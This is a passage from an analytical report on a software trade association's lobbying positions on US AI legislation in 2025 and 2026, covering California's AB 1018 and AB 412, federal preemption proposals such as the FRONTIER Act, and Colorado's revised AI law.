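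BSA was one of more than 70 opponents, and there is no good way to separate Albright's influence from theirs. Opponents outside the technology industry included hospitals, doctors' groups and the University of California. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the Judicial Council of California, the state courts' policymaking body, opposed the bill unless Bauer-Kahan amended it. The council estimated that the bill would cost up to $300 million a year and warned that courts could lose the tools they use to assess defendants before trial. Public agencies' cost estimates persuaded some people who would have discounted a trade association's, which is presumably why Albright publicised the Water Board's estimate.

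Bauer-Kahan revived the bill on 21 August 2026 in a much weaker form. In its alert *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), the Orange County Business Council (OCBC) called the changes meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill. The text of 28 August, in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), met several of the objections Albright had made a year earlier.

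| Albright's objection in 2025 | The bill on 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| It covered mundane tools | Left out transportation and spreadsheets, and covered only systems that evaluate a particular person using personal information |
| It made general-purpose developers responsible for other companies' uses | Exempted generative AI unless someone intended or advertised it for evaluating people in consequential decisions |
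| It required third-party audits | Dropped the audits |
| It had too many enforcers | Still allowed several public bodies to sue |

The new version also dropped impact assessments. BSA had asked Congress to require them in its 2024 agenda, and Albright had recommended them again when he argued against AB 1018. The final bill therefore required less testing from developers than BSA had said it would accept, and it left out the first thing the co-sponsors wanted.

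Even this version died when it did not pass by the end-of-session deadline, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The last step recorded in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* is from 30 August, when the bill was ready for a final Senate vote. Legislators did pass SB 947, a narrower bill on which BSA had testified. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, it would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss workers based solely on an automated system. Its main duties fall on employers, and in mid-September it was waiting for Newsom's decision.

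### The general argument

In December 2025, Albright turned his objection about responsibility into a general principle in BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*. He argued that each company should be responsible for what it can control. A developer can assess the risks in training a model, while a bank that buys the resulting tool to detect fraud best understands how it works on the bank's own transactions. He added a third group, integrators, which build other companies' AI into their software. He cited BSA's framework for managing AI risks and NIST's similar one as guides to what each type of company should do.

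The post also discussed liability, meaning who pays when something goes wrong. Albright preferred either clear legal obligations for each role or a *duty of care*, under which a company is liable if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. He cited Colorado's AI law, which imposed this duty on developers and deployers and presumed they had met it if they took the steps it listed. He opposed *strict liability*, under which a company can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. He wrote that it makes no sense to hold the egg supplier liable if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill.

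The egg example is weaker than it looks. Strict liability for products normally requires a defect, so a supplier of sound eggs would have a strong defence if the bakery caused the illness by undercooking them. The case is harder when the eggs were bad and the customer can't prove that the supplier was careless. A rejected job applicant is often in that position, because the vendor holds the evidence about how its hiring program works.

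A software company's control over how its product is used also depends partly on its own choices. It can forbid certain uses in its contracts or require customers to report problems, and so learn more about what happens to its product. If the law makes a company responsible only for what it already controls, the company has less reason to learn what customers do with its product.

Both the developer and the user of a tool can contribute to a harm. The Assembly committee described a tool for assessing criminal defendants that developers had trained on just 452 people in Ohio. Several other states then adopted it. Under Albright's principle, the developers would answer for the small dataset and the other states for using the tool on a different population. That division is reasonable, but a defendant with a wrong score would need records from both the developers and the state to work out who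 was at fault.

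## 2026: a proposal for limited federal preemption, and bills in Congress, Colorado and California

In January 2026, Albright proposed a rule for deciding which state AI laws Congress should override. He called it "Preempt With Precision" and explained it in BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026). Under this rule, when Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach would override state laws on the same issue but leave other state laws in force.

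This was far more modest than the 2025 moratorium, because Congress would have to write a rule before the states lost any authority. Albright argued, plausibly, that it would also make bipartisan agreement easier. A Democrat who would never vote to leave hiring software unregulated might agree to replace a state rule on dangerous models with a similar federal one. The principle also gave BSA a position it could defend in state capitals.

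### The frontier-model example

Albright used frontier models as his example. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to assess safety, publish safety documents and report serious incidents. New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. He thought the subject suited Congress because the dangers include weapons of mass destruction, which are often a federal matter.

The federal law Albright proposed would require a company whose frontier model posed certain risks to write a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces those risks, and to disclose relevant information about the framework. Congress could also set voluntary disclosure standards. A company that met them would get a *safe harbour*, meaning protection from state transparency requirements.

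The safe harbour would matter most for state disclosures that the mandatory part had not already replaced. If California required such a disclosure, it could not penalise a company that met the voluntary federal standard instead. This gives companies a reason to meet the federal standard, but it also lets a voluntary standard replace a mandatory state law, which fits awkwardly with a principle of exchanging state rules for federal ones.

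The proposal's effect also depends on how broadly "the same issue" is defined. SB 53 requires incident reporting, which Albright did not list among the federal duties. If the issue is frontier safety as a whole, Congress would remove California's reporting rule without replacing it, but the rule would survive if the issue is only safety frameworks.

Albright said states could continue to protect consumers, combat fraud and improve workplace protections. Under his principle, they would also keep their laws on high-risk AI until Congress passed its own. Those laws matter more to most of BSA's members than the example he chose, which would neither hurt nor help most of them much. The 44 companies on BSA's July 2026 membership list include OpenAI, which trains frontier models, but also Docusign, Dropbox and Zoom.

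### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on 4 June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models for three years. It would leave in place laws on the use of AI, laws that apply generally, and common law claims such as product liability.

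Much of this fits Albright's principle. Federal frontier rules would replace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar Illinois bill that also requires audits. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names two other California laws that the draft would override, at least in part, with less in return:

- AB 2013 requires developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would concentrate transparency duties on frontier developers.
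- SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would leave this to voluntary standards from NIST.

On a strict reading of Albright's principle, both laws would stand until Congress passed binding rules on the same subjects.

In his statement for BSA, Albright called the draft "credible and substantive" and a strong basis for further bipartisan work. He welcomed its support for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, and its renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. He also said BSA would offer input on model definitions, regulatory thresholds, and auditing and reporting requirements. He was probably asking politely for changes, given his objections to audits in AB 1018. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, another technology trade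 group, said more bluntly in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk.

Albright praised the draft but did not mention its most disputed part, a three-year bar on state laws, so his praise was not an endorsement of that provision. He had published a principle on preemption five months earlier. He may have left the subject out to avoid damaging a bipartisan effort, or because BSA's members disagreed about how far preemption should go.

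### How much should Congress override?

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in detail in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the override was too broad. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The draft defined development to include fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording.

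He compared this to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses overrode a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate. Similarly, a state might say it was regulating how companies offer chatbots to children, but if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court could treat the law as a rule on development.

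Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new AI law and a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office said the draft would preserve laws on the use of AI and general laws on such material. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so it is hard to predict how courts would rule on either state's law. Bullock's general worry is still reasonable, because companies would have a strong incentive to test the phrase in court.

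He wanted Congress to override only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, in exchange for federal rules on the same subjects. Albright had made a very similar proposal in January.

Others opposed the override more generally. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a "federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported a "hard no" from the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

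Much of the industry wanted broader preemption than the June draft offered. The draft would have left state laws on the use of AI in place, so a company selling hiring software would have gained little from it. In a letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee on 10 July, BSA (2026) asked for a national framework that would cover both the development and use of AI and preempt "corresponding state obligations". Shaundra Watson, a senior policy director at BSA, signed the letter.

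The letter is compatible with Albright's principle of "precision", which lets Congress override state rules only on matters it has regulated itself, without limiting how much it regulates. But the letter asked Congress to legislate on a much larger subject, and Congress would override many more state laws if it agreed.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, supported its case for preemption with an estimate by its chief economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it deserves very little weight.

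### From the FRONTIER Act to December

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the three areas Bullock had named. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

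The sponsors also changed the thresholds, one of the subjects Albright had offered input on. Annual audits would apply only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Few of BSA's members are likely to meet that test. The definition of a frontier model still mattered to them because it counted the computing used in both the original training and any later substantial modification. A company that heavily modified another developer's very large model might need legal advice on whether it had become a frontier developer.

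The narrower override won over some critics. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft, now backed the bill, according to the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The office's *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". BSA does not appear in it.

In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson still objected that the override would start immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. The new bill had also dropped the three-year limit. The timing problem applies to Albright's principle too, because Congress can pass a national rule long before anyone is ready to enforce it. Albright did not say whether state laws should remain in force in the meantime.

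On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of another revision, which would let states keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | State rules it would displace |
|---|---|---|
| January | Albright's principle | Rules on any AI issue for which Congress has set a national approach |
| June | Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years |
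| July | BSA's letter to the Senate | Rules corresponding to a federal framework on both development and use |
| July | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| November | Trahan's revision | Rules in those areas that are less protective than the federal ones |

The November version conflicts with Albright's principle because a developer would have to meet both the federal rule and any stricter state rule on the same issue, which is the patchwork he wanted to avoid. Some states might decide that the federal rule was enough, but they could later reverse that decision.

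Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill she and Obernolte introduced will have to start again if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The next House will have a Democratic majority, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely.

### Colorado replaces its AI law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first US law with broad duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Albright cited its duty of care approvingly in December 2025. By spring 2026, Trump had criticised the law in an executive order, a large AI developer had sued to overturn it, and the Justice Department had joined the case. Colorado legislators introduced SB26-189 to replace the law.

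On 4 May, Albright opposed the replacement for Colorado's AI law. In BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), he said it would broaden the law's scope, disrupt existing contracts between developers and deployers, and make developers responsible for decisions "outside of their control". The next day, BSA (2026) asked legislators to focus on high-risk systems and replace the liability provisions with a duty of care tied to specific compliance steps.

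Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189 on 14 May. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, describe the amended law as a lighter framework. The bill removed the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Developers must instead give deployers documentation on a system's uses, limits and risks. Deployers must tell people when a system is used in an important decision, and let anyone who gets a bad result correct errors and ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

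Albright was partly right about scope. The law covers the same areas as before, such as jobs, housing and health care, but a wider range of technology. As Marmor and colleagues explain, a system no longer has to infer anything, so even a program that checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range could qualify. The program would still have to materially influence an important decision. The law also exempts fraud prevention and cybersecurity, which several BSA members sell.

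He was also right about contracts, though the change is easy to defend. Suppose a vendor sells a hospital chain a program that ranks job applicants, and the contract makes the hospital cover any legal claims against the vendor. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, the vendor can't use that clause to make the hospital pay for the vendor's own discrimination. Vendors will have to renegotiate some contracts, but they will lose only the protection from having to pay for their own conduct.

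The enacted law gives much less support to Albright's complaint about liability. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility, and neither has to pay the other's share. After a biased rejection, for example, a court will have to decide how much of it came from the program and how much from the manager who relied on it. The law also protects developers when a customer uses a product in a way the developer did not intend. This is fairly close to Albright's view that each company should answer for what it controls. However, he was commenting on the bill as introduced, and legislators may have softened it in the ten days before Polis signed it.

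BSA preferred the old law, which imposed more compliance duties but gave companies that met them some legal protection through a presumption of reasonable care. The new law requires less paperwork, but a company sued for discrimination has no such presumption. A large vendor that already runs impact assessments could reasonably prefer the old law.

Polis's public remarks don't show whether the new law is good for business. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quoted him praising "the minimum amount of regulation", but the quotation follows a description of a separate bill he signed the same day, on reviewing state rules. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored SB26-189, addressed the subject more directly, calling the earlier law "pretty aggressive" and saying he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

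### AB 412 and the records of AI training

Before California's legislators returned to session in August, Albright attacked a bill on copyright and AI training in BSA's *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question*. Under AB 412, copyright owners who believed that a model had been trained on their work could ask the company that developed or substantially modified the model whether it had. The company would have 30 days to investigate and reply.

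Albright's main argument was that a request might identify the work only by its copyright registration number. If a novelist sent a company the number for her book, the company could look up the title, author and registration date, but the record doesn't contain the novel. The company would have to find a copy to compare with its training data. The US Copyright Office issued more than 441,000 registrations in 2023, and no searchable database links the numbers to the works. One copyright owner could also ask about thousands of works at once.

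This is a good objection to the form of the request. A company may be able to find a book by its title in a well-labelled collection, but it can't reliably find a photograph or short story it copied from the web that way. Legislators could largely solve the problem by requiring owners to supply a copy of the work and limiting the number of works in a request. Albright proposed neither change in his post. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has criticised the bill on similar grounds, so software companies are not the only ones to raise the concern.

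The case for such a bill is that copyright owners can't inspect the training data. The developer holds most of the evidence, and without it an owner may never learn whether they have a claim. Albright agreed that transparency in AI development was an important objective, but he did not explain how else an owner could find out.

He also argued that the records may not exist, because companies clean, replace and delete datasets, suppliers go out of business, and the bill would cover models built years ago. These are real difficulties for old models, though legislators could require better records for new ones. Two of his other points are weaker. He said developers convert training data into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model processes, but software can normally turn tokens back into readable text. He also cited California's privacy law, which encourages companies to delete personal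 data they no longer need, but most of a published novel is not personal data.

Albright warned that the bill would apply not only to AI laboratories but also to hospitals, banks and manufacturers that adapt existing models, and said these companies rarely receive the original training data. But he acknowledged that they would have to disclose information only about the data they had used themselves. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own clinical notes should usually be able to say whether it had included a particular novel, though it might have to pay to set up a system for receiving requests.

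His claim that artists could become targets is even weaker, because the duty to respond falls on companies that develop or substantially modify a model, and most artists who use AI tools do neither.

AB 412 also shows how much the choice between the federal proposals matters to BSA. The June draft might have blocked the bill, since Trahan's office said the draft would override California's existing law on training-data summaries. The FRONTIER Act would not preempt AB 412, because the bill concerns copyright rather than catastrophic risk. Under Albright's principle, California could pass AB 412 and enforce it until Congress wrote a national rule on the same subject.
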